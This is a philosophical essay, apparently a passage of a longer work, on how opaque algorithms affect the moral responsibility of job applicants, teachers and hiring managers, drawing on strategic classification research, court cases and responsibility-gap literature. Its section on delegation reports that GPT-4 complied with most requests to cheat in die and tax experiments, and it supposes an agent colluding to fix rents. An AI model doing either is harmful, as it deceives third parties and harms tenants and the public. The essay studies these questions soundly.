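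Sometimes people know the criteria but cannot meet them. Cofone and Strandburg give age and a prior criminal record as examples of traits that are impossible or too hard to change. If a system hires only people under 30, a 50-year-old has no chance even if she knows the rule. She is not at fault for the rejection either way, so hiding the rule does not make her less responsible. She may still benefit from knowing it, because she can put her time into a career that is open to her.

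On Vaassen's definition, a system with published criteria is transparent even to an applicant who never reads them, because the applicant could have. That applicant may have the same 8 percent chance as someone from whom the criteria are hidden, but doesn't have the same excuse. A defender of step 1 can explain the difference by tracing, which grounds responsibility for a result in an earlier choice that foreseeably led to it, in this case the choice not to read the criteria.

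### Responding to a hidden rule

Computer scientists use the name "strategic classification" for the study of how people change themselves or their applications to get a favourable decision. In the standard model, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016, a firm such as a bank publishes its rule for approving loans. Each applicant then makes the easiest change that secures approval, if approval is worth the trouble. The firm foresees this and sets a stricter rule than it otherwise would.

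In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) drop the assumption that applicants know the rule. Applicants instead infer a rule from a sample of other people's details and results, and respond to that. The "price of opacity" is the firm's error rate when applicants respond to the inferred rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the real one. It doesn't measure how much control applicants lose. It can even be negative, because some of the people whom secrecy keeps out are bad risks.

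Ghalme and colleagues prove that when keeping the rule secret changes an applicant's result, it always changes it from approval to rejection. Applicants who know the rule already make any worthwhile change that would get them approved, so a mistaken guess about the rule can't get anyone approved who would otherwise have been rejected.

A small mistake about the pass mark can make many people fail. Suppose the mark is 70 and applicants can raise their scores by up to 10 points. If they all believe the mark is 71, only those who start between 60 and 61 wrongly give up. If they all believe it is 69, everyone who starts between 60 and 70 fails, because people stop improving once they think they have done enough. Most of them raise their scores exactly as planned and fail because they were wrong about the mark by one point.

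Secrecy is certain to increase the firm's errors if it changes the results of more than twice as many people as the firm would misjudge under a published rule. Suppose the firm would misjudge 5 percent of applicants under the published rule, and secrecy changes the results of 12 percent from approval to refusal. At most 5 of those 12 points can be corrections, so at least 7 are new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 2 points.

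Ghalme and colleagues tested the model on 20,222 real loan records from the lending platform Prosper, with simulated responses from applicants. They counted applicants as qualified if Prosper itself had given them a good enough risk score. Secrecy raised the firm's error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few examples, and by about 4 points even when each had seen 4,096. Among qualified applicants who would have passed under a published rule, roughly half failed when they had seen only a few examples.

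The platform also recorded social connections, so the researchers could simulate what borrowers would learn from their contacts. One borrower would have received a loan if she had given her true details. But nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she changed her application and was refused because of the changes. Another changed the right things, but not enough to reach the threshold. A third, who had few contacts, overestimated how hard it would be to qualify and did not try.

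The borrower who changed a good application caused her own refusal, since she would have got the loan without the change. But she was trying to avoid refusal, and her plan was reasonable given what she had seen. To blame her is to blame a careful response to misleading evidence. Her case supports the argument better than a wrong guess does, because acting on her intention made the outcome she wanted less likely.

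*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) considers people who see past rules but not the current one, like students who know last year's admission cut-offs. These people respond to an average of the old rules that gives more weight to recent ones. They lose nothing by this if the rule never changes, but a decision-maker who is still learning keeps revising the rule, so people respond to one that is out of date. In the worst cases, the decision-maker makes many times more mistakes than if it had published each rule. Learning by repeated attempts is therefore limited, since years of experience can mislead someone about a system that its owner regularly retrains.

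A firm may also announce several possible rules and use only one. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) give the example of a coding interview that will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. They assume that applicants are cautious and prepare only if they can ensure that they would pass under every announced rule. Some people who could have passed the actual interview therefore don't try, and others prepare more than they needed to. For those who prepare for both topics, the link between intention and outcome is as reliable as it is for someone who knew the topic in advance, but they have to do more work.

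Hikri and Rosenfeld also found that a firm can gain from telling people only that its rule is one of several. On one artificial data set, accuracy rose from 88.4 percent with a single published rule to 99.2 percent with three possible rules. If the actual rule stays the same, adding possible rules can never make it easier for an applicant to guarantee a pass. But a firm that can use ambiguity may choose a different rule, and in another simulation the average burden on qualified applicants first fell and then rose as the number of possible rules increased. The price of opacity therefore doesn't guarantee that firms will benefit from publishing everything, and the level of disclosure that makes a firm most accurate may not be the one that gives applicants the most control over the result.

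The effects of poor information also depend on how people interpret it. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) compares people who take a vague signal about the rule at face value with people who weigh it against their prior beliefs. As the signal gets worse, the gap between groups that find change easy and groups that find it hard can grow without limit if people take the signal at face value, but it stays bounded if they weigh it against their prior beliefs. The group that can change more easily sometimes suffers more, perhaps because its members act more readily on bad information.

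An applicant may learn from a published rule that a system rewards management experience, but still not know which course or job would provide it. According to *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025), finding the best plan is computationally hard for people who are unsure of both the rule and how their efforts would affect their own qualities, but manageable for people who are unsure of only one.

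These results depend on assumptions about how people calculate, and none of them measures responsibility. But they support step 2, and they show that ignorance can lead people to give up on goals within their reach or to damage good applications, as well as causing random failure.

### The Houston teachers' ratings

Between 2011 and 2015 the Houston Independent School District rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, EVAAS compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average. The district divided the result by its standard error and sorted teachers into five bands, with those below −2 in the lowest. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and in each of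 the three school years to 2014 it removed between 20 and 25 percent of them.

SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and would not show them to the teachers or the district. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher. Even a known mistake was hard to fix, because changing one teacher's data meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which could alter everyone else's scores.

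The teachers' union and several teachers sued, arguing that they could not check their scores and that the system was too vague to tell them how to earn better ones. In May 2017 the court allowed the first claim to proceed because teachers had no meaningful way to verify their scores. It rejected the vagueness claim, the one closer to Vaassen's complaint, on the grounds that the district had warned teachers that low scores could cost them their jobs and had explained in general terms how the system measured them. The district settled in October. American School & University (2017) reported that the district agreed to stop using EVAAS and to pay $237,000 in legal fees.

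A rule is unconstitutionally vague only if it amounts to no standard at all, so the ruling does not show that teachers knew how to raise their scores. Nor did anyone prove that they didn't know. According to the National Education Policy Center's summary, the teachers alleged that EVAAS was incomprehensible and therefore very difficult, if not impossible, to use to improve their teaching.

Common sense probably gave the teachers some guidance. One of their experts accepted that EVAAS scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results, so a teacher who found ways to raise those results could expect a better rating on average. Teachers could not have controlled other influences even if they had seen the code. The statewide average depended on other people's teaching, and the teachers argued that EVAAS did not properly allow for factors such as parents. Chance also mattered. Their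 expert saw no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99, but only the teacher with −2.01 would be in the lowest band. Opacity was therefore one of several reasons why a teacher's efforts were not reliably connected to her rating.

The teacher's rating is also a separate outcome from her students' learning. She could watch her students and adjust her lessons, so she may have been largely responsible for what they learned. If the argument is right, she was less responsible for the rating.

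### Scores that job applicants do not see

The Houston teachers at least knew they had scores. In January 2026 two job seekers in California, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks applicants for large employers. In their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, they accuse the company of collecting sensitive and often inaccurate information about unsuspecting applicants and scoring them from 0 to 5. According to Mondaq, they also allege that the software filtered out low scorers before anyone read their applications. Kistler told the *New York Times*, "they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issues".

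Eightfold denies the allegations. Jacobs reports in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce* that, according to a spokesman, the company relies on information from candidates and employers and does not scrape social media. The case is now in federal court. In October 2026, Mills described it in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* as still testing whether scores like these fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law on consumer reports.

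Kistler's complaint about feedback closely resembles Vaassen's about GOV-1. If her allegations are true, her position was worse in one respect, because people who don't know a score exists cannot try to find out what affects it. They can still want the job and prepare for it in the obvious ways. How much they lose depends on how far the score departs from common sense, and the public allegations don't show how far that is.

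The Act requires companies that compile such reports to let people see them and dispute errors. An applicant could then correct a wrong employment date, which would restore some control. But someone who learns that her score is a 2, and that the data behind it are all correct, still doesn't know what would raise it to a 4. So if the plaintiffs win, the scores could become more accurate without applicants learning how to improve them.

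### Fault and credit

If the argument holds, a rejected applicant is less at fault when the system is opaque. Suppose two people want a job with the strict system but are too lazy to prepare. One knows the criteria and gives up an 80 percent chance of getting the job, while the other has no way of knowing them and gives up an 8 percent chance. They are equally responsible for not trying, but the uninformed one is less at fault for not getting the job, because diligence would probably have made no difference. An applicant who worked hard on the wrong pair is even less at fault. Friends who say she should have gone into management are judging her by information she did not have.

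Credit falls in the same way. A woman who guesses the right pair deserves less credit for being hired than someone who knew it, just as Ben deserved less than Ana. But she deserves full credit for learning a language and running a team, because she did both in a dependable way. She may also have every right to the job. If she is the best candidate, the employer has good reason to appoint her, however she became the best.

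The argument implies that applicants with connections are more responsible for being hired. Suppose a friend in the ministry tells one applicant which two qualities count, so this insider has an 80 percent chance, while an outsider who guesses has an 8 percent chance. Calling the insider more responsible sounds wrong if it means that the insider is more admirable. A defender can answer that responsibility concerns how far the result is the insider's own doing, and that praise also depends on whether the insider came by the knowledge fairly. The insider would also have less of an excuse after a rejection. Opacity therefore reduces responsibility mostly for people without inside contacts.

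The argument does not imply that the responsibility an applicant loses passes to somebody else. A deployer may be to blame for keeping its criteria secret, but that is a separate fault and does not grow just because applicants are less responsible for their results. Some deployers also cannot see what their systems' decisions depend on. The Houston district acted on scores that it could neither calculate nor check, so its officials had some of the same trouble influencing the results as the teachers they were judging.

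## Why people who decide through an opaque system may be less responsible

Philosophers were asking about the responsibility of decision-makers like the Houston officials long before Vaassen wrote. The debate began with machines that learn.

### Machines that nobody can predict

People usually hold the operator of a machine responsible for what it does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer responsible when it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) explains this division in terms of control. A manual describes what a machine will do in normal use, so an operator who has the manual can predict and control the machine.

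Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory make it harder to hold anyone responsible for what they do. Matthias describes a lift system that adjusts its own settings to traffic in order to shorten waiting times. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its settings since leaving the factory, so nobody there could have predicted or prevented the delay. This is a responsibility gap, in which blame seems called for but no person had enough control to deserve it.

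Better engineering would not remove all such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error must sometimes try things that turn out badly. Matthias also describes how programmers lose control as their methods change. Someone who writes every line of a program can find and correct any mistake in it. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so its programmer can only run test cases and check the output. If the network keeps learning while in use, the test results go out of date.

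Matthias relies on the control condition but builds knowledge into it. For him, a person has control only if they know the particular facts surrounding their action and can freely choose among alternatives on that basis. Opacity therefore reduces control by reducing knowledge, much as it does in Vaassen's argument. However, Matthias does not measure control by how often things go right. In a footnote, he considers a statistic that 97 percent of lifts run within 1 percent of their best performance. He replies that this does not guarantee against errors, so it does not help to decide who is responsible for one. This standard is very demanding, since drivers are responsible for most of what they do with their cars even though they cannot guarantee that their brakes will work.

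In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines a robot aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft identified its target correctly, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. Sparrow asks who is to blame for this war crime. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and they can neither control nor predict the choices of a machine that learns from experience. Sparrow argues that blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. He also argues that the machine cannot be responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.

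That leaves the commanding officer. Officers who order long-range artillery to fire accept the risk that shells will land in the wrong place, and they are responsible if they do. Sparrow thinks the same may be true of a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence but don't determine what it does, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths.

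Sparrow also relies on the control condition, but in the officer's case he thinks another agent's choice threatens control, not a lack of information. He compares the weapon to a child soldier. A commander who sends a child assassin may be more likely to kill the intended victim than one who drops a bomb from a great height, but Sparrow believes the commander does not control the child. So on his view, a person can have a fairly reliable way of causing a death and still not be clearly responsible for it.

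This is consistent with step 1 of Vaassen's argument, which makes a reliable link necessary for responsibility but not sufficient. But it conflicts with Usher's theory. Usher held that the neuroscientists who steered Professor Plum's reasoning were a robust source of the murder he committed. By the same measure, a commander with an obedient child assassin would be highly responsible. Usher's verdict seems better here, since few people would excuse the commander.

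Sparrow's argument also depends on the machine making its own choices in some strong sense that he admits he cannot fully explain. If a hiring system does not make such choices, the artillery comparison applies and its user remains responsible. Even for weapons, Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible.

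### Why the developers may not be to blame

Sparrow noticed that the difficulty of assigning responsibility remains even when a human makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may fire because a computer has marked an approaching aircraft as hostile. If the computer is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible for the result.

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) examines a similar problem in hiring. Herbert, a personnel manager, has to fill an important management post. If he rejected April, a Black woman, because of her race and gender, he would be to blame. If instead his company used a fully automated system that ranked April last for the same reasons, she would suffer a similar wrong, but no person would have rejected her.

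Baum and colleagues want somebody to be responsible in such cases, partly because people who expect blame for bad decisions have a motive to take care. They also think justice requires it. Many people helped to build and install the system, so April, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, may reasonably want someone to admit the wrong and make amends.

The developers are obvious candidates. They did not decide about April, so any responsibility they have for her rejection must be indirect, arising from some earlier fault such as careless testing. Baum and colleagues doubt that there is always such a fault:

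- So many people contribute to a system that it may be impossible to find one whose mistake led to the rejection.
- Developers often lack data on characteristics such as sexual orientation, so they cannot easily test for bias against the people who have them.
- A well-tested system may still fail when an applicant combines features in an unusual way.
- The developers may have built the least biased system possible, in which case they did nothing wrong even if it discriminates in rare cases.

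How far a lack of foresight excuses developers depends on how precisely they must have been able to foresee the harm, as with John and the treadmill. If they must have been able to foresee April's rejection in particular, they are not to blame for it. But if it is enough that they could have foreseen harm to somebody, developers who know that hiring systems tend to disadvantage some group may be responsible for April's rejection. Having built the best possible system is a stronger excuse, because foreseeing the harm does not make a justified choice wrong.

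Baum and colleagues conclude that companies often need a human in the loop, someone like Herbert who receives a recommendation and makes the decision. They allow exceptions when there is no time for a human to decide, as in some self-driving cars, or when little is at stake, as with film recommendations. Matthias had rejected a similar remedy for a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, because clinics would use the machine precisely where they had no expert to check its results.

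### Responsibility under a description

Being in the loop does not automatically make Herbert responsible. According to Baum and colleagues, people are responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know it "under relevant descriptions". Suppose a woman flips a switch, which turns on a light and, through a fault she could not have foreseen, electrocutes her neighbour. Baum and colleagues adopt a view associated with Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, on which these are three descriptions of one action. She may be responsible for that action under the description "flipping the switch" but not under the description "electrocuting the neighbour".

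Herbert's position is similar if he follows a biased recommendation that comes without an explanation. The system is officially accredited, so he reasonably believes it is fair. He knows he is rejecting April, but he is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her. He is therefore responsible for "rejecting April" but not for "discriminating against April", although he did both in a single decision. April can fairly ask him why he trusted the system, but she would be mistaken to resent him for racism.

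An explanation would weaken his excuse. If Herbert learned that the system had marked April down for her race and gender, he would know that following the recommendation was discrimination. If he learned instead that it had relied on her college, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the college was historically Black and the neighbourhood mostly Black, and check how the system had rated similar candidates. Even if he remained unsure, he would be in a position to know that rejecting her might well be discriminatory.

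This is a problem for the argument because many personnel managers already know that hiring systems can be biased. If knowing that a decision might be discriminatory is enough to make someone responsible, these managers may be responsible even without an explanation. Baum and colleagues could answer that a general warning applies to every candidate and gives Herbert no particular reason to look again at April's application, whereas an explanation that mentions her college and postcode does give him one.

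Whether an excuse is reasonable can also change over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how judges in several US states used risk scores in parole and sentencing. A 2016 investigation of 7,000 defendants' scores reported that the scores predicted reoffending poorly and seemed racially biased. It also found that judges did not fully understand how the algorithm worked, partly because it was proprietary. A judge who had good reason to trust the scores before the investigation was in much the same position as Herbert, but one who read the findings and kept using the scores without asking questions had a weaker excuse.

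### When the person and the system disagree

Baum and colleagues think Herbert's position is worse when he disagrees with the system. Suppose he reads the ten best applications himself and puts April in his top three. She has relevant experience and excellent grades from Yale, speaks a useful foreign language, and has worked abroad. The system leaves her out of its top three without explanation.

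The system may be biased, or its output may reflect something that Herbert missed, such as that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. His reasons for choosing her are good but not conclusive, and he cannot compare them with the system's. Whether he keeps April or drops her, his choice is arbitrary. He would have the same problem if he wanted to harm the company by hiring someone unsuitable. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not directly responsible for the decision, because he cannot tell whether he is wronging April by following the system or harming the company by overruling it.

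Something similar happened in 1988, when the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 passengers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two nearby warships had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian but did not challenge the *Vincennes*, because their captains thought its sophisticated Aegis system gave its crew information they lacked. The captains faced Herbert's question of whether the disagreement came from a mistake or from better information.

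Whether such a choice is arbitrary depends on how accurate Herbert and the system are. Suppose each judges correctly whether a candidate belongs on the shortlist 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 68 percent of candidates and are right about roughly 94 percent of those. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so Herbert might as well toss a coin. If the system is instead right 90 percent of the time, it is right in about 69 percent of disagreements, and Herbert has a reason to defer to it.

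Baum and colleagues accept that a track record can sometimes solve the problem this way. But they point out that Herbert and the system may have equally good records, and that a record in hiring is hard to establish because a company seldom finds out whether it chose the best applicant.

They also argue that an unexplained recommendation is pointless when Herbert agrees with it and undermines his responsibility when he disagrees. The first claim is too strong. In the example where Herbert and the system are equally accurate, he can accept the 68 percent of judgements they agree on and spend his time on the other 32 percent. He could interview April again or ask a colleague to read her application. If he could easily have done either but tossed a coin instead, he is at least responsible for gambling with her application.

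### Why Herbert needs reasons

Baum and colleagues argue that Herbert could best resolve the disagreement if he knew the system's reasons, as he would with a human adviser. They use "reasons" to mean the information that led to the system's recommendation and the part each piece played, without assuming that the system is aware of anything. The information may be false, which is one thing Herbert needs to find out.

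Herbert and the system may differ on the facts, such as how much experience April has, in which case he can check her application. Or they may use the same facts but count them differently. In one version of the case, April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The system therefore gives her Yale degree no weight and counts the bribe against her as evidence of poor character. Herbert, who has few scruples, also disregards the degree but counts the bribe in her favour because it suggests a rich and well-connected family.

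Now suppose Herbert learns only that the system would have recommended April if her mother had not paid the bribe. From this counterfactual explanation, he knows what would have changed the result, but not whether the bribe cancelled the value of the degree, counted against April directly, or both. He agrees with one of these judgements and rejects the other, so the explanation does not help him much. If he knew the role and weight of each reason, he could compare them with his own and make a decision he understood.

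Applicants have different needs from the people who decide about them. Vaassen's student wants to know which changes would improve the chances of a job, and a counterfactual explanation can identify those changes. Herbert cannot change April's past and has to judge whether the recommendation is sound.

### Knowing what one is doing and being able to steer it

Baum and colleagues start from what a person knows about their action, while Vaassen starts from whether a person's intention reliably produces the result. These approaches overlap in the disagreement case, where Herbert's ignorance prevents him from pursuing his goal. Baum and colleagues say this may threaten his control as well as his knowledge, but they do not develop the point.

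Vaassen's argument covers people who know what they are doing. April knows that she is applying for a job, but she may not know how to get it. A clerk may learn from a full explanation that a system is discriminating but have no authority to overrule it. Baum and colleagues need not blame the clerk, because the epistemic condition is only one requirement for responsibility. But their argument does not address the clerk's excuse, which is a lack of control.

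The epistemic argument deals better with indifference. Suppose Herbert reads that the system has marked April down because of her race, does not care, and approves the recommendation to go home early. He is clearly to blame for discriminating against her. But step 1, read literally, excuses him, because it requires a link that begins with an intention to discriminate or to avoid discriminating, and he had neither intention.

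A defender of step 1 could ask instead how reliably Herbert would have avoided discrimination if he had meant to. He could have avoided it easily with the explanation, so he is responsible in that case, but without it he would have had little idea which recommendations to reject. This version of step 1 fits the judgments of Baum and colleagues about both situations. It also improves on the original, since people are often to blame for harms they foresee but do not intend.

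The two arguments still give different results when a system has a good track record. If Herbert used to be right 80 percent of the time and now defers to a system that is right 90 percent of the time, he has a more reliable way of making good appointments, but he still cannot tell which of his decisions are discriminatory. He may therefore be more responsible for the general quality of his appointments and still have an excuse for what happened to April.

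### Setting a goal and leaving the means to the system

Herbert considers each recommendation before he acts, but other decision-makers state a goal and let a system work out how to reach it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether delegating in this way makes people more willing to cheat.

Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could make more money by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used a machine. Some machine users wrote a rule for each number, such as reporting a 6 whenever the die showed a 1. Others chose one of three sets of training data, which showed honest reports, occasional cheating or constant cheating. The rest set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".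 A second study, with 801 people, made the machine optional, and about half of those who had the option used it.

| How participants reported the rolls | People in study 1 | People in study 2 | Honest in each study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 152 | 205 | 95% |
| By writing rules for a machine | 142 | 104 | about 75% |
| By choosing training data | 150 | 103 | about 50% |
| By setting a goal | 153 | 99 | about 15% |

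The figures for machine users in the second study include only people who chose to use one.

The last figure looks worse than it is, because only one of the seven dial settings counted as honest and someone choosing at random would have had a 14 percent chance of picking it. But random choice does not explain the whole result. Between a third and a half of the people who cheated with the dial chose maximum profit, compared with the roughly 17 percent expected if they had chosen randomly among the six dishonest settings. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers people reported instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

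Köbis and colleagues suggest that vague instructions make cheating easier because people don't have to state the lie. Co-author Zoe Rahwan says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, that AI "creates a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". Vagueness cannot be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell by about 20 percentage points among people who had to specify every false report in a rule.

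The experiments do not show that people who used a machine were less responsible for the cheating. The ten rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents. A machine could earn more only by reporting false numbers, as anyone who thought about it could see. In a separate test, people mostly predicted correctly how a machine would behave after learning from each set of data. The machine users therefore had a dependable way to get extra money and could have known that it involved lying. They would have no excuse under either Vaassen's argument or that of Baum and colleagues.

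The experiments also do not directly show that people felt less responsible. The researchers asked participants afterwards how guilty and how responsible they felt, but found no clear way to interpret the answers. The participants' behaviour fits the idea that a machine gives people a convenient way to feel less responsible, but it does not establish that this is why they cheated.

In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a person or a language model. In the die task, they asked for dishonesty about equally often whether they were instructing a person or a model. But the language model GPT-4 carried out 93 percent of requests to cheat as much as possible, while human assistants carried out only 42 percent, even though they could earn a bonus by complying. In a similar task about declaring income for tax, GPT-4 carried out 61 percent of such requests and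 human assistants 26 percent.

If people are more responsible for an outcome when their intention leads to it more reliably, those who ask a machine to lie are more responsible for the lie than those who ask a human assistant, who may refuse. So a machine may make people feel more distant from a lie while making their request more likely to produce it.

### Agents that choose their own methods

AI agents, which carry out whole tasks for a user, often have many ways to reach a goal, whereas the machines in the die experiments had only one way to raise the payout. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that vague instructions give agents more discretion over how to act. Köbis and colleagues mention a rent-pricing algorithm whose advertised aim was "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The US Justice Department sued the algorithm's maker over an alleged price-fixing scheme.

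Suppose a landlord tells an agent to get the highest rents it can, and the agent does so by colluding with other landlords' agents. The landlord meant to raise rents and had a reliable way of doing it, so he is responsible for raising them. Whether he is also responsible for fixing prices depends on what he knew, or should have known, about the agent's methods. Herbert is in a similar position, except that he sees each decision before it takes effect.

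*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) proposes a compatible rule for AI agents that break into computer systems to test them. The rule draws on the law of principals and agents, which covers people who act on another's behalf. The user remains responsible for the AI agent's foreseeable actions and can never pass all of that responsibility to the maker of the model or the tool. The rule assumes that neither the model nor the tool contains hidden malicious instructions. It doesn't specify how precisely the user must foresee what happens, the same question that arose about April and the developers.

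A user may be able to foresee very little in detail. According to *AI Agents are not ready*, control over an agent is spread across the underlying model, its standing instructions, tools, safety filters and supporting software, none of which the user can observe or change.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) questions whether starting a machine counts as delegation. When one person delegates a task to another, the second person takes on both the power to carry it out and the responsibility for doing so. Pressing a start button is arguably more like activation, after which the machine only executes the input it received, however adaptive its behaviour. If so, the user cannot claim to have handed responsibility to the machine. But the user is not necessarily to blame for everything the machine does. The woman who flipped the light switch also started an automatic process, and she was not to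 blame for her neighbour's death.

Organisations could name someone to take responsibility for an agent. An opinion article in Undark (2026) proposes that every agent have a publicly named human owner who authorises what it may do and answers for it even if it exceeds those limits. The owner would also have an absolute right to pause or disable it. People harmed by an agent would then have somebody to turn to. But a person can accept a duty to answer for an agent without being morally to blame for actions they could not foresee.

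Another risk is what *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), following Madeleine Elish, calls a "moral crumple zone", in which people without meaningful control are there merely to absorb liability. An owner's right to stop an agent guards against this only if the owner can tell in time that something is wrong. An owner who sees what the agent is doing but not why may be no better able to judge it than Herbert was to judge the system's ranking of April.

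## The reply that a system can be opaque and still reliable

An obvious objection to step 2 of Vaassen's argument is that people often reach goals by means they do not understand. A driver follows a route planner through an unfamiliar city and arrives on time, and a patient relieves a headache with a tablet. If opaque tools can link intentions to outcomes this reliably, people who rely on opaque systems may be as responsible for the results as anyone else.

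Medicine has many examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although nobody is sure why it helps. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London, whom Vaassen cites, used such cases to argue that the results of careful trials are often better supported than the theories that would explain them, and that trusting the theory can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, for example, because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed that they were wrong. London concluded that where doctors know little about underlying causes, they should not give up accuracy for an explanation, and should use each system only for tasks at which tests have shown it to be accurate.

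People who judge others can be just as hard to understand. A loan officer may decide in seconds because an applicant looks scruffy, and later sincerely give a different reason. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that human decisions are often opaque in this way, even to the people who make them. They support a right to some explanation of automated decisions, but they object to requiring algorithms to disclose their inner workings, since nobody requires judges to describe their brain activity. They think ordinary reasons should be enough to explain both human and automated decisions.

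Hill sets out this reasoning in two premises in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent. The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true, because human decisions might also be too opaque. Günther and Kasirzadeh go further in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, arguing that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in some situations.

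### What a person has to know

Vaassen's argument applies to secretive hiring committees as well as to GOV-1, so it does not need a double standard. In one respect he asks more of human deciders than Zerilli and colleagues do. Suppose committee members mark down candidates with foreign-sounding names without realising it. They can honestly report that a candidate's references were weak, but the report leaves out something that reliably affects their decisions. Vaassen is concerned with what would change the result, whether or not anyone involved would give it as a reason.

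He also has an answer to the medical examples, which resemble his volume switch. The patient with a headache and the doctor who prescribes lithium both know what to do without knowing how the drug works, whereas GOV-1's applicants do not know what to do.

The route planner is a harder case because the driver doesn't know which roads lead to her destination, only that the planner's directions will take her there. Similarly, suppose an applicant to GOV-1 hires a coach who tells her each month what to do next but never says why. The coach's advice raises a client's chance of a job from 8 to 80 percent. The applicant knows almost nothing about what GOV-1 rewards, yet her intention to get the job leads to her getting it as dependably as if she knew everything.

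Vaassen could reply that the coach's client does know one way to change the result, which is to follow the coach. That saves step 2, but it means that knowing how to reach a goal can just be knowing whom to trust. Opacity then reduces responsibility only for people who have no dependable guide. The client can still complain about her autonomy. She learns of each demand only when it arrives, so she can't decide in advance whether the career is worth the time it will take from her family or her sitar. Vaassen presents the loss of responsibility as following from the loss of autonomy, but the client has most of her responsibility despite lacking much of her autonomy.

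### Trusting what nobody can inspect

Like the coach's client, people who decide through a system often supply a goal and leave the means to something they don't understand. They need a way to tell whether it is reliable. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, addressed this problem for computer simulations, which can involve too many steps for any scientist to follow. They argued that scientists should trust the results if the simulation is a reliable process, a view they call computational reliabilism. Evidence of reliability can come from four sources: formal checks of the program and comparisons with real data, tests of whether the results survive changes in the assumptions, the past successes and failures of similar methods, and expert knowledge.

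*Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends the view to machine learning. On this account, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and an algorithm is reliable if its outputs are true most of the time. Durán adds that reliability is a tendency to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, including ones that have not come up yet, and not merely a good track record.

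Durán judges a system by its fit with established knowledge and its acceptance by critical communities of researchers, as well as by its technical performance. A notorious face classifier shows why he doesn't rely on accuracy alone. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals, and reported that it was right about 95 percent of the time. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggested that the original result was not a fluke of the method. Durán still denies that the network can justify believing that anyone is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing in the study connected these to the shape of a face.

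A system can also be reliable in one place and not in another. Durán's example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, although reports suggest that IBM exaggerated that success. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched the best judgement of local doctors. A Danish hospital that relied on the American record would have misjudged how reliable the system was for its own patients.

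Computational reliabilism is a theory of justified belief, and it has mixed implications for responsibility. If Herbert, the personnel manager, uses a well-tested system, he has good reason to believe that he is appointing suitable people, which supports giving him credit when he does. But the same reason excuses him when the system makes a rare mistake, and a better record can strengthen both his claim to credit and his excuse.

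### Commanders and their weapons

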